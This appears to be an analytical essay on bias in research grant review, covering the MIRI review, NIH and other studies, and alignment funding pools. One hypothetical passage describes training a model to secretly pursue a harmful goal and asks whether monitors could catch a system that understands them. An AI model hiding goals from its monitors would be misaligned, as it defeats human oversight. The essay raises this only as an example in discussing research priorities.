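However, it was mainly Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers, not the professors, who judged the agenda unpromising. They worked on AI safety and preferred other approaches. MIRI notes that all four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. One adviser cited an improvement to a popular reinforcement learning algorithm as an example of good research in the area. Another wrote that MIRI tries hard to find the right model, whereas the adviser preferred to assume that developers will get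 something wrong, and to design systems that are robust to it. The adviser thought this difference "would lead to a relatively different research agenda", but still considered MIRI's general approach worth someone's time.

This is better evidence of a disagreement between schools than anything the professors wrote, but it doesn't necessarily show bias, since the advisers presumably chose their approach because they thought it was better.

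Soares suspected that the real disagreement was over how hard alignment would be without a principled theory, and how easily basic research could change the kind of AI that people build first. As a hypothetical example, suppose an adviser and a MIRI researcher agree that a paper is a small step towards a theory of reasoning. The adviser thinks there is a 5% chance that safe AI will need such a theory, and the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance. The paper is then worth ten times as much to the researcher, and reading it more carefully would not narrow the gap, because they already agree about its quality.

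Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better than the others. He had also collaborated with MIRI, so his optimism could come from expertise, shared beliefs or personal ties, and one adviser's opinion isn't enough to tell these apart.

MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that is true, the poor reviews are weak evidence. For example, if good work had an 80% chance of poor reviews and bad work had a 90% chance, poor reviews would lower a 50% probability that the work was good to only about 47%. However, researchers whose work was weak would also have good reason to give this warning.

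### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

The two least popular papers each give a way of assigning probabilities. *Inductive Coherence* gives one that respects logical relations between claims, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gives one that respects observed patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π considers a 5 as likely as a 3 in a digit they haven't seen. Soares was interested in the papers because the simple methods for achieving these two goals conflicted. MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which achieves both.

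In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount of $1.25 million was two and a half times the previous rate and close to the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere.

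Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the increase. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had given logical induction "a very positive review". Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with those qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. Second, it had by then made more grants in AI safety, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It also said that it would not usually make such a grant based on the review alone, and that its advisers' arguments on balance still left it sceptical.

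The favourable review gives some support to MIRI's claim that the earlier papers were steps towards something better, which their reviewers could not have known from the papers alone. It doesn't show that those reviewers misjudged the papers, because the new reviewer was judging different work. It is also unclear whether the new reviewer was an outsider. An interest in AI safety may have put this reviewer closer to MIRI's school than the professors were, but Open Philanthropy did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning, according to a 2018 email quoted by a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post.

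One enthusiast is also easy to find if a funder asks enough people. If each qualified researcher had a 10% chance of loving a paper, a funder who asked ten would find at least one admirer about 65% of the time. Open Philanthropy did not publish how many researchers it asked. Still, it concluded only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. One well-informed admirer is better evidence for that conclusion than for the claim that the research is probably good.

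### One case and no comparison group

The concessions, the faulty proofs and the objections to MIRI's definitions make it fairly likely that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were modest papers on their own. The low opinion of the whole agenda depended much more on disputed beliefs about future AI. The professors could be right about the mathematics while the advisers were wrong about the agenda, or the reverse.

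Neither judgement measures cognitive particularism, because the same reviewers did not assess a comparable set of papers from the machine learning school, and no panel sympathetic to MIRI assessed these ones independently. One adviser found the HOL paper about as promising as other AI safety research, but this was a rough comparison and covered only the most admired paper. Only nine of about 17 reviews were published, and MIRI and Open Philanthropy chose the papers together for reasons that had little to do with testing reviewers.

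Open Philanthropy continued its support in 2019 with $2,652,500 over two years, writing that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In August 2024 Abram Demski, a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of a change of strategy. MIRI had made policy and communications its priorities because it thought alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time, so the closure is not much evidence that the theory had failed. The success of deep learning since 2016 is more damaging to the programme, because the advisers had thought the programme least likely to be useful if deep learning succeeded.

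## Why close reviewers are kinder in some studies and harsher in others

Christiano, the Open Philanthropy adviser who had collaborated with MIRI, tended to like its research more than the other advisers did. But the medical school's evaluators marked down proposals close to their own work. Some other studies of grant review also suggest that close reviewers are kinder, while others suggest that they are harsher.

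### More results on both sides

At the NIH, applicants gained when members of the review panel had cited their work. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 applications to the panels that judged them, and compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members in the previous five years. Some of these members were "permanent" (serving four-year terms) and had more influence than the temporary members, who were similarly qualified. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1% in this draft, and by 2.2% (from 20% to about 20.4%, for example) in the published version that Teplitskiy and colleagues cite. To separate information from bias, Li also needed to measure the quality of rejected applications. NIH applicants have often nearly finished the research when they apply, so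 Li could match even rejected applications to papers published soon afterwards and count their citations. Bias would help related applicants whatever their quality, whereas better information would help only the good ones and hurt the bad ones. Li found both, and estimated in the draft that ignoring these connections would lower the quality of the funded research by 2 to 3%. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate the costs of bias".

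*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) found that close reviewers were harsher. It covered 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Two reviewers scored each application separately, knowing who the applicant was, and rated their own expertise on a five-point scale. The published estimates imply that a reviewer who claimed one more point of expertise gave a score about 0.28 points worse, also on a five-point scale. This is weaker evidence than the medical school experiment because reviewers were not assigned at random, and 90% of them worked in or very near the applicant's area. Reviewers also rated the application and their own expertise at the same time, so some may have claimed more expertise after writing a harsh review.

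Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, studied similar applications and found the reverse, with close reviewers giving better scores. They used 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical research. They measured how similar each proposal's title and summary were to the reviewer's publications using a language model. One endocrinologist, for example, was rated very close to a proposal on treating pre-diabetes and very distant from one on neurons in brain disorders. On a scale from 1 (the best fifth of scores) to 5, the closest quarter of reviewers gave an average of 2.85 and the others 3.01.

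This gap is small, and it doesn't come from comparing reviewers of the same proposal, so the close reviewers may have received better proposals. Fields can also differ in how generous their reviewers are, as *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) argues for machine learning. But the funded proposals scored by close reviewers went on to produce fewer publications and citations than the rest, which we wouldn't expect if they had been better proposals. Even so, only close reviewers' scores predicted how well a project would turn out. They made their large errors when they gave high scores, and were fairly accurate when they gave low ones. So, as at the NIH, close reviewers seem to have been both better informed and too optimistic about work in their own area.

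A natural compromise is to choose moderately close reviewers, as Wang and Sandström recommended. *When Cognitive Proximity Leads to Higher Evaluation Decision Quality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines 923 scores that 35 academics gave to companies applying to Beijing Innofund, a city fund for small technology firms. It reports that moderately close evaluators said they were the most confident in their scores. The paper uses this confidence as its measure of decision quality, but evaluators can be confident and wrong. Closeness also had only three levels, the curve was statistically weak (p < 0.1), and confidence hardly fell between the middle level and the closest. The result is therefore no evidence that moderately close evaluators judge better, or that they are kinder.

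### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the Beijing study, which did not compare how kind the evaluators were, and the MIRI review, which had no comparison group.

| Case | What "close" meant | Names hidden? | Did reviewers confer? | What they judged | Close reviewers were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British committees (Travis and Collins) | Same camp | No | Yes | Grant proposals | Kinder, in members' opinion |
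| Fellowship panels (Lamont) | Similar topic, taste or discipline | No | Yes | Fellowship proposals | Kinder to similar work but tough on their own field, by their own account |
| Behaviourist referees (Mahoney) | Agreed with the result | Yes | No | An invented manuscript | Kinder |
| *PLOS ONE* (Teplitskiy and colleagues) | Close in the co-authorship network | No | Not in the first round | Manuscripts | Kinder |
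| Medical school (Boudreau and colleagues) | Shared keywords | Yes | No | Short proposals | Harsher |
| Swedish competitions (Wang and Sandström) | Shared references or topics | No | Unclear | Grant proposals | Mostly kinder, judging by the awards |
| NIH (Li) | Had cited the applicant | No | Yes | Grant proposals | Kinder |
| US biomedical programme (Gallo and colleagues) | Rated themselves expert | No | No | Grant proposals | Harsher |
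| Novo Nordisk Foundation (Franzoni and colleagues) | Similar publications | No | Only after scoring | Grant proposals | Kinder |

No single column in the table separates the studies where close reviewers were kinder from those where they were harsher. Whether they reviewed grant proposals or finished manuscripts doesn't explain the difference either, since both groups include studies of grant reviewers.

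The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile because both studies looked at closeness of topic in biomedical proposals, with names visible and reviewers scoring separately. One difference not shown in the table is that Gallo and colleagues' reviewers typically read one application at a time, for a programme with no formal budget limit, so they had no competing proposals from other fields to mark down. The Novo Nordisk reviewers sat on a committee for several years, scored many proposals, and could use high scores to steer money towards their own field.

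None of the four explanations below fits every row. The most plausible account is probably that specialists notice more flaws in any work on their topic but are more forgiving when the work comes from their own school. Each study would then have measured a different mixture of these two effects.

### Same topic, different school

A reviewer who works on the applicant's topic may be an ally or an opponent. A reader made this point about the medical school experiment in a comment on *Evaluating New Ideas* (Foss, 2014), a post on an organisations blog. The reader had seen journal reviewers support members of their own tightly defined school, while reviewers from a neighbouring group might reject the same paper. Boudreau stood by the explanation that specialists see more flaws, and called in-group explanations popular "conspiracy theories" that still lacked proof.

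Both could be right. Suppose specialists take off *f* points for flaws that outsiders miss. They also add *s* points if the work comes from their own school and take off *s* points if it comes from a rival one. If a share *p* of the close reviewers are allies, their average score differs from the outsiders' by

$$s(2p-1) - f$$

Let *f* be 1 and *s* be 1.5. On average, close reviewers are then one point harsher than outsiders if half of them are allies, but 0.2 points kinder if 90% are. The same people, with their prejudices unchanged, can thus look harsh in one study and kind in another, depending on how the researcher decides which reviewers count as close.

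Most of the table fits this explanation. Keywords and self-rated expertise identify everyone who knows the topic, and those reviewers were harsher. Co-authorship mostly identifies allies, and citation probably does too, since researchers cite work they find useful more often than work they reject. Mahoney's study is the clearest case, because he kept the topic fixed and changed only the conclusion.

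Citations can also reflect something other than agreement. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) found that reviewers at two computer science conferences scored a submission about 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale when it cited their own work, after allowing for the paper's quality and the reviewer's expertise. Gratitude or vanity may explain the higher scores. Li's measure is based on reviewers citing applicants, so flattery is a less likely explanation there.

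If specialists include both allies and opponents, they should also disagree with each other more than outsiders do, and there is some sign that they do. In Gallo and colleagues' data, the two reviewers of a weaker application differed by 1.09 points on average when they were more expert and by 0.95 when they were less so. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Experts picked for a particular application disagreed slightly more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Neither study recorded anyone's school of thought, though, and experts may disagree because each notices different flaws.

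The Novo Nordisk result doesn't fit this explanation well. Its measure of closeness should pick out opponents as readily as keywords do, yet the close reviewers were kinder. The explanation could still be right if most of the foundation's applicants and committee members happened to belong to the same school of thought, but nobody has checked this.

A researcher could isolate the effect of school by writing two proposals to forecast cod stocks, one by modelling old catch records and the other by running trawl surveys, and having independent readers confirm that they are about equally well planned. Four groups would then score both proposals with no names attached: cod modellers, cod surveyors, seal modellers and seal surveyors. If topic knowledge makes people harsh, both cod groups should give lower scores than the seal groups. If school matters, modellers should prefer the modelling proposal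 and surveyors the survey proposal, whichever animal they study.

Experiments on real reviewers are feasible, since Boudreau counted 52 published ones that ran inside working review systems. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) describes a plan to randomly assign at least 490 reviewers a proposal either close to or far from their own work, and to compare their predictions with what the projects later achieved. This trial could show whether closeness itself makes reviewers more accurate or too optimistic, but it wouldn't distinguish allies from opponents.

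### Whether reviewers know the applicant's name

Reviewers can't favour a friend if they don't know whose proposal they are reading. An external reviewer in the French hospital grant competition admitted that "we are lenient with the people we know" (*Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation*). Hidden names could explain why the medical school's evaluators were harsh while reviewers at *PLOS ONE*, the NIH and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were kind.

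Gallo and colleagues tested this, and their result counts against it, since their reviewers saw the names and were still harsher on work close to their own. Mahoney's referees favoured the result that suited them even though they didn't know who had written the manuscript. Close reviewers can therefore be kind without personal favour, and seeing the names is not enough to make them kind.

Close reviewers may still be less harsh when they know who the applicant is. In Gallo and colleagues' final model, an increase of one standard deviation in expertise worsened the score by 0.09 points when reviewer and applicant were both senior, but by 0.40 points when both were junior. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers know more about applicants' past work and use that knowledge to temper their criticism. In the medical school experiment, where evaluators didn't see names, their seniority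 made no difference. Alternatively, junior reviewers might be more thorough.

Some of what looks like personal favour may be deference to reputation. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) compared submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, that their authors had already posted online with submissions they hadn't. Better-known authors received higher ratings in both groups, but their advantage was larger when reviewers could look up the names, especially for borderline papers. As at *PLOS ONE*, though, reputation could explain a gap between close and distant reviewers only if it were stronger among the close ones.

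The best experiment would vary whether reviewers see the author's name and how close they are to the author independently of each other. *Science Utopia?* (2026) describes a version with AI reviewers. Each paper went to reviewers with similar expertise but different distances from the first author in the collaboration network. They scored it under conditions that separated the effect of seeing author information from the effect of learning how they were connected to the author. Learning of the connection had no detectably larger effect on reviewers who shared a collaborator with the author than on strangers. But AI reviewers have no friends or former students, so this result is hardly evidence about human reviewers.

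The design would work with people if a researcher showed the names to a random half of the close reviewers and a random half of the distant ones, because a human reviewer who judged the same paper twice would remember it. If the gap between close and distant reviewers is the same with and without names, personal favour isn't causing it. Specialists sometimes guess the author when the names are hidden, so the researcher should also ask each reviewer to guess.

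### Speaking up in committee

In the two studies where close reviewers were harsher, at the medical school and in Gallo and colleagues' programme, reviewers scored proposals alone. The British committees and the NIH panels, where close reviewers were kinder, met and talked, so their members could argue for a proposal as well as score it.

Li's estimate depends on reviewers' influence. If an applicant does better when the permanent members know her work, the likely reason is that the panel listens to them more. But influence only amplifies a reviewer's preference, so if the members who had cited an applicant had been harsher than the rest, giving them more influence would have lowered her chances. The NIH destroys individual scores after each meeting, so Li couldn't check whether these members had already been kinder when they scored alone.

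Li also used a simple model, from the theory of strategic communication, to work out when a committee should listen to a biased expert. Suppose proposals are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in quality, and the committee has a better use for the money if a proposal is worth less than 6. Only the expert can judge quality, so an unbiased expert would recommend everything above 6. A modeller who privately adds one point to any modelling proposal recommends every one above 5. These are worth 7.5 on average, so the committee should still follow her advice, even though it will fund some modelling proposals worth less than 6. A modeller who adds five points recommends everything above 1. Those proposals are worth only 5.5 on average, so the committee does better to ignore her. Moderate favouritism can therefore influence funding more than extreme favouritism, provided the committee knows how biased the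 expert is.

The French competition offers an example of blatant favouritism. An observer saw the panel react strongly against members who defended their own disciplines too hard, and the president told one of them that not every project that member had reviewed could be perfect.

Advocacy can't be the whole explanation. Close reviewers at *PLOS ONE* were kinder in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's report. So were the Novo Nordisk reviewers before their committee met, though they knew they would meet and may have scored with the coming argument in mind. Lamont's panelists also said that experts were tough on their own field in meetings, where one might expect them to argue for it.

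Discussion changes reviewers' scores. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), ICLR scores moved closer together after reviewers could read each other's reports. But if a close reviewer gives 8 and a distant one gives 4, they could converge on 7 or on 5, and only the first would raise the applicant's average. A funder could test the close reviewer's influence by recording every score before and after discussion, and by asking the closest reviewer to stay silent on a random half of the proposals. If scores rise more when that reviewer speaks, the reviewer's advocacy is helping proposals that resemble their own work, whereas if scores fall, the reviewer is persuading colleagues of the proposals' flaws.

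### Competing for the same money or credit

A close reviewer might also be harsh because the applicant is a rival, and there is some evidence that competition distorts reviews. Balietti and colleagues had 144 participants draw pictures and anonymously review each other's work for a place in an exhibition (described by one of the researchers in Social Science Space). They linked competition to self-serving reviews and found that it also made reviewers disagree more. Popov (2025), in *Tactical Refereeing and Signaling by Publishing*, argues on theoretical grounds that peer evaluation becomes less reliable when places are limited.

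Competition for scarce resources doesn't explain well why close reviewers are harsher in some studies. Money was scarce at the NIH, where more than 80% of applicants fail, but panellists favoured applicants whose work they had cited. Direct co-authors were also kinder at the highly selective economics journal that Carrell and colleagues studied. Close reviewers were harsh in Gallo and colleagues' programme, which had no formal budget limit.

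Rivalry for money should have been strongest in a trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, because applicants reviewed other proposals in the same competition. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025) evaluated the trial in *Applicants as Reviewers*. Stafford, one of the evaluators, reports in *Distributed Peer Review* that reviewers close to a proposal's discipline gave neither higher nor lower scores than distant ones, and that the team could not detect any strategic scoring. He thinks most applicants acted in good faith and didn't know how to manipulate the scores to their own advantage.

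But the trial tested rivalry for money more than rivalry for credit. When everyone applies to one fund, a sociologist loses as much if a grant goes to a historian as if it goes to another sociologist, so she has no special reason to mark down the sociologist. She would have a reason if the other sociologist were about to answer the question she is working on. That rivalry would be confined to very close work, and would be easy to miss in a comparison of whole disciplines.

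Researchers in the same area can also benefit from each other's success. In a guide to NIH review that Li quotes, one reviewer imagines sitting on a panel and thinking "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". Like the modeller in Chile, this reviewer could gain citations when another researcher in the area wins a grant, but the grant may also pay for the experiment that lets that researcher make a discovery first. Whether two researchers in the same area are mainly rivals or allies probably depends on how similar their questions are.

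A funder could isolate rivalry for money by dividing the applicants at random into two groups with separate budgets and asking each one to review close and distant proposals from both. Marking down a proposal in the other group wouldn't improve the reviewer's own chances of a grant. If applicants are harsher on proposals in their own group, they are protecting those chances. If they are equally harsh on close proposals in both groups, competition for this money isn't the reason. Rivalry for credit is harder to assign at random, but the funder could ask reviewers in advance which questions they expect to publish on within a year, then check whether they are harshest on proposals that address those questions.

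## What the evidence predicts for small alignment review pools

The medical school in Boudreau's experiment used 142 evaluators to award $30,000 in prizes. In 2025, twelve people recommended grants of $34.33 million, many for AI safety, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Alignment research has far more money than it had when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016, but few people decide who gets it, and they disagree about which approaches are promising. Studies of other fields support some predictions about how these people will judge proposals, and the funders could test those predictions.

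### Who judges alignment proposals

Coefficient Giving (2026), formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to allocate around $1 billion that year to AI safety and to preventing biological catastrophes. It was trying to hire at least ten people for five teams and described itself as "acutely capacity-constrained". Its Technical AI Safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, warns that most of the money philanthropists hope to spend in this area depends on "a tiny number of grant and investment advisors".

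Each of these advisers can have a lot of influence. According to a remark in the discussion of *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a post by a member of Coefficient's technical team, a new grantmaker who wants to prioritise an area has a good chance of making a lot of work happen there. The grantmaker's school of thought could therefore matter before anyone has written a proposal.

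The Long-Term Future Fund paid for smaller and more speculative projects. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, it had five managers in June 2020. The managers stepped down in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they closed the fund instead of handing over its name because its record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement". Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with one full-time head and a vacancy for an associate.

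The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises the donor Jaan Tallinn. Each of its twelve "recommenders" estimates how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to follow each recommender rather than simply averaging their scores. An applicant can therefore win a large grant from one enthusiast even if the others are unimpressed. The fund planned for twelve recommenders again in 2026, and it changes them every round, although some return.

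The 2026 recommenders had about 200 proposals and an official time budget of 30 hours. One of them complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the work took much longer, that recommenders often relied on AI summaries, and that the writer had probably read no application in full. The organisers replied that recommenders had to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50. Even if they spent no time skimming the rest, they would have 36 minutes for each of the 50. A reviewer with that little time will probably rely more on a general opinion of the approach than a reviewer who has a day to check the details.

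Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, announced a platform that uses a similar method for several donors at once. He expected them to give $15–25 million in the first round and named seven confirmed evaluators, two of them from MIRI. Two of the seven, Nate Soares of MIRI and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, were also among the nine Survival and Flourishing Fund recommenders who agreed to be named in 2025, so the two lists name 14 different people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, says he has taken part in four of that fund's rounds. Two more of the seven, Habryka himself and Caleb Parikh, had managed the Long-Term Future Fund.

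Other pools are small too. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* counts six AI grantmakers at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. At ARIA, a British government research funder, the programme director and at least three expert reviewers judge each full proposal to the Safeguarded AI programme. At least two of the reviewers must come from outside the agency.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project used a more conventional procedure. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required this panel to be independent of the researchers who had helped applicants improve their proposals, and allowed each funder in the coalition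 to score by its own criteria. These protections are sensible, but they applied only after the first stage had eliminated about seven in eight applications. The criteria at that stage included relevance to the project's aims, which schools of thought are likely to disagree about. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

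At MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, mentors choose their own trainees. This is hardly favouritism, since a mentor has good reason to pick someone who wants to work on the mentor's questions. But a school of thought with no mentors at MATS gets no trainees there, and some of the field's next reviewers will come from MATS. Some trainees will review grants almost at once, because MATS also offers places as junior grantmakers on Coefficient's technical team.

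### What each school counts as good work

Alignment research has no official list of schools, and many researchers belong to more than one. A rough division looks like this.

| School | What its members count as good work | A common objection from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | A definition or theorem that clarifies how an ideal reasoner should think and decide | It may have little to do with the neural networks that companies build |
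| Experiments on current models | A measured result about a real system that others can reproduce | It may not hold for much more capable systems |
| Interpretability | An account of a model's internal workings that correctly predicts its behaviour | It may explain only a small part of the model |
| AI control | Safeguards that prevent harm even if a system tries to cause it | They may fail against a system much cleverer than its overseers |
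| Provable guarantees | A proof that a method is safe under stated assumptions | The assumptions may be false in practice |
| Cognitive and social science | Evidence about people or institutions that helps developers decide what AI should do | It may not tell them how to build a system that does it |

The Alignment Project was open to several of these schools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, which is the aim of control, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The funded projects range from economics to the mathematics of training.

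Its seven advisers, who guide the direction of the research, also value different things. In statements published by the UK AI Security Institute, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser both praise approaches that seek "provable guarantees of alignment". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, hopes that technical research will clarify how severe the risks are. The psychologist Marcelo Mattar thinks cognitive science offers essential insights. These statements are compatible, and an adviser can value more than one kind of work, but they would conflict mainly when there is not enough money to fund every kind.

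Suppose a researcher proposes to train a model to secretly pursue a harmful goal and then test whether a monitoring system catches it. A reviewer who works on AI control gives the proposal 5 out of 5 because it tests a safeguard that a company could use next year. A reviewer from agent foundations agrees that the experiment is well designed but gives it 2, because they think catching a weak model reveals little about a system that understands its monitor better than the monitor's designers do. The first reviewer might give 2 to a proposal for a theorem about ideal reasoning, because it wouldn't produce a safeguard that a company could use soon. The two reviewers could agree on every technical detail of both proposals and still rank them differently.

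### How often a small pool misses a school

Suppose 5% of alignment researchers belong to a certain school, and a funder picks *n* reviewers at random from the whole field. The chance that none of them belongs to the school is

$$P(\text{none}) = 0.95^{n}$$

The chance that a random pool includes no member of the school is 0.60 with 10 reviewers and 0.006 with 100. A funder who wanted a 95% chance of including at least one member would need 59 random reviewers. It could instead invite someone from the school, which would require far fewer reviewers.

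Having several funders helps only if they use different reviewers. If three funders each pick ten reviewers separately, the chance that all three miss the school is about 0.21, compared with 0.60 if they all use the same ten people. The alignment funds' reviewers only partly overlap, so the real chance is somewhere between the two.

Funders don't pick reviewers at random. Habryka wants his platform to serve people with "a wide variety of worldviews", and he says Tallinn has long recruited people with quite different perspectives. A funder who does this well can represent more schools of thought with ten people than a random draw would with 50. But a funder who invites acquaintances, or people whose writing they admire, could easily end up with fewer schools than a random draw of the same size.

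A small pool can make a small school's funding erratic without reducing its average share of the money. Suppose twelve recommenders are drawn at random, have equal budgets and fund only their own schools. A school with 5% of the potential recommenders has none in the pool in 54% of rounds and gets nothing. In the other rounds it gets at least a twelfth of the money, and its average over many rounds is still 5%. But a research group has to pay salaries every year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs its main round once a year, so a group that depends on it may close before a sympathetic recommender is drawn.

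### The Norwegian AI centres

A recent Norwegian competition shows that a fairly large pool can still leave applicants without a reviewer from their own field. In 2024 and 2025 the Research Council of Norway invited applications for national AI centres from a wide range of disciplines. It had 1.3 billion kroner to award, received 50 applications and funded six. *Trust, transparency, and disciplinary alignment in research funding evaluations* (Krumsvik and Johansen, 2026) describes what happened to a consortium that wanted to study AI in education.

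By the applicants' count, 36 of the 43 experts came from computer science and other technical fields, and only one from educational science. That person was not on the panel of four that reviewed their proposal. Its members were a professor of information systems, a professor of digital innovation and marketing, a professor of informatics, and an adviser in data science. Three of the four declared themselves specialists in the proposal's subject. The applicants had suggested 14 experts on AI in education, but the council put none of them on the panel. It also refused the applicants' request for a new panel or extra reviewers.

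If the council had picked panels of four at random from its 43 experts, the education researcher would have had about a 9% chance of sitting on any given panel. But the council could have assigned that person to the education proposal on purpose, so randomness was not the real problem.

This is weak evidence of cognitive particularism. Krumsvik and Johansen were rejected applicants, and Krumsvik had led the consortium. They acknowledge this, and that they had no access to the panel's discussions and cannot establish bias. They don't compare the success rates of education and computer science proposals, or report how many of the 50 applications came from technical fields. If about 42 did, the fields of the council's experts matched those of the applications almost exactly.

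Their best evidence is the written assessment, which praised the proposal's "robust methodological approach", including its randomised trials, but later complained of "a lack of quantitative elements". A panel that didn't understand the field could have written this, but so could a competent panel that combined the opinions of two members who disagreed. The medical school experiment suggests that distant reviewers should have been lenient, although marketing and education are probably further apart than any two fields within a medical school.

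The account is more useful as a warning about how funders measure expertise. A professor of information systems may reasonably feel like a specialist on a proposal about AI and education because they know about AI. Alignment funders could misjudge expertise in a similar way, since an expert on training neural networks may claim to be a specialist in all of alignment without knowing why anyone would work on ideal reasoning.

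### Why a larger panel can be worse for a small school

Suppose a panel of four reviewers from school A and one from school B has to rank two equally good proposals, one from each school. Every reviewer adds 0.5 points to the proposal from their own school. Each score also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Four of the five reviewers add the bonus to A's proposal, which raises its average by 0.4. Only one adds it to B's, which raises that average by 0.1. A's proposal is therefore ahead by 0.3 points before any noise. The noise in each average has a variance of 1/5, so the noise in the difference has a variance of 2/5 and a standard deviation of 0.63. The chance that B's proposal still comes out on top is

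$$P(B \text{ outranks } A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{2/5}}\right) \approx 0.32$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 20 reviewers in the same mix, the 0.3-point lead stays the same but the standard deviation of the noise in the difference falls to 0.32. B's proposal then wins only 17% of the time.

If close reviewers are harsher, as at the medical school, the bonus becomes a penalty and the results are reversed.

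| Panel | Reviewers add 0.5 to their own school | No effect of school | Reviewers subtract 0.5 from their own school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from A, 1 from B | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| 16 from A, 4 from B | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| 10 from A, 10 from B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Chance that B's proposal outranks an equally good proposal from A.*

A larger panel reduces luck, and luck was the only thing that helped B's proposal in the first column. The panel's composition matters more than its size. A small pool disadvantages a small school mainly because it may include nobody from that school, but a large pool with the wrong composition does so more reliably.

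Strict selection makes the disadvantage larger. Suppose the five-person panel scores 100 equally good proposals, 80 from A and 20 from B, and funds the top ten. About 12% of A's proposals get funded, but only 3% of B's. If the proposals also vary in quality, with a standard deviation of 1, the gap narrows to about 11% versus 7%. The Alignment Project funded fewer than 8% of its applicants, so a bonus too small to notice in a typical score could still affect who gets funded.

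The half-point bonus is invented and may be too large. At the medical school, the scores of the closest and most distant evaluators differed by 0.86, about a third of the standard deviation of 2.6. With a bonus of a third of a standard deviation, B's proposal would outrank A's 38% of the time with five reviewers and 26% with 20.

The calculation also assumes that the panel averages its scores, which fits the Alignment Project better than the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Under the Fund's method, the reviewer from school B could direct money to B's proposal without persuading anyone else, provided Tallinn trusts that reviewer enough.

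### Predictions, and what would refute them

Studies of other fields disagree about whether reviewers are kinder or harsher to work close to their own, but in alignment funding, close reviewers seem more likely to be kinder. Where they were harsher, as at the medical school, the reason may be that specialists noticed flaws that outsiders missed. Most alignment reviewers know the field, so there are fewer outsiders to compare them with, and the remaining difference is between allies and rivals. This argument is only moderately strong, because a reviewer from agent foundations may still find faults in a theorem that an experimentalist would never notice, which would make close reviewers harsher.

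A funder could test this with a version of the proposed cod experiment, in which reviewers from two schools, A and B, score matched pairs of proposals, one from each school. If reviewers give their own school's proposals a half-point bonus, A's reviewers should score A's proposals 0.5 points higher than B's on average, and B's reviewers should favour B's by the same amount. The two groups' preferences would then differ by a full point. If they hardly differed, the prediction would be wrong. If each group preferred the other school's proposals, reviewers would be harsher on work that resembles their own.

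With the noise assumed above, this experiment would detect a one-point difference about 80% of the time with only four reviewers from each school, each scoring eight pairs. A single reviewer from school B could provide enough scores by reading more pairs, but then nobody could separate the school's preferences from that reviewer's own.

A second prediction is that a small school's funding will rise and fall as the reviewers change. The published results of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round give some idea of how much the choice of recommenders could matter. The fund divided its recommenders into a Main Track of six and Freedom and Fairness Tracks of three each, and all of them could evaluate the same applicants.

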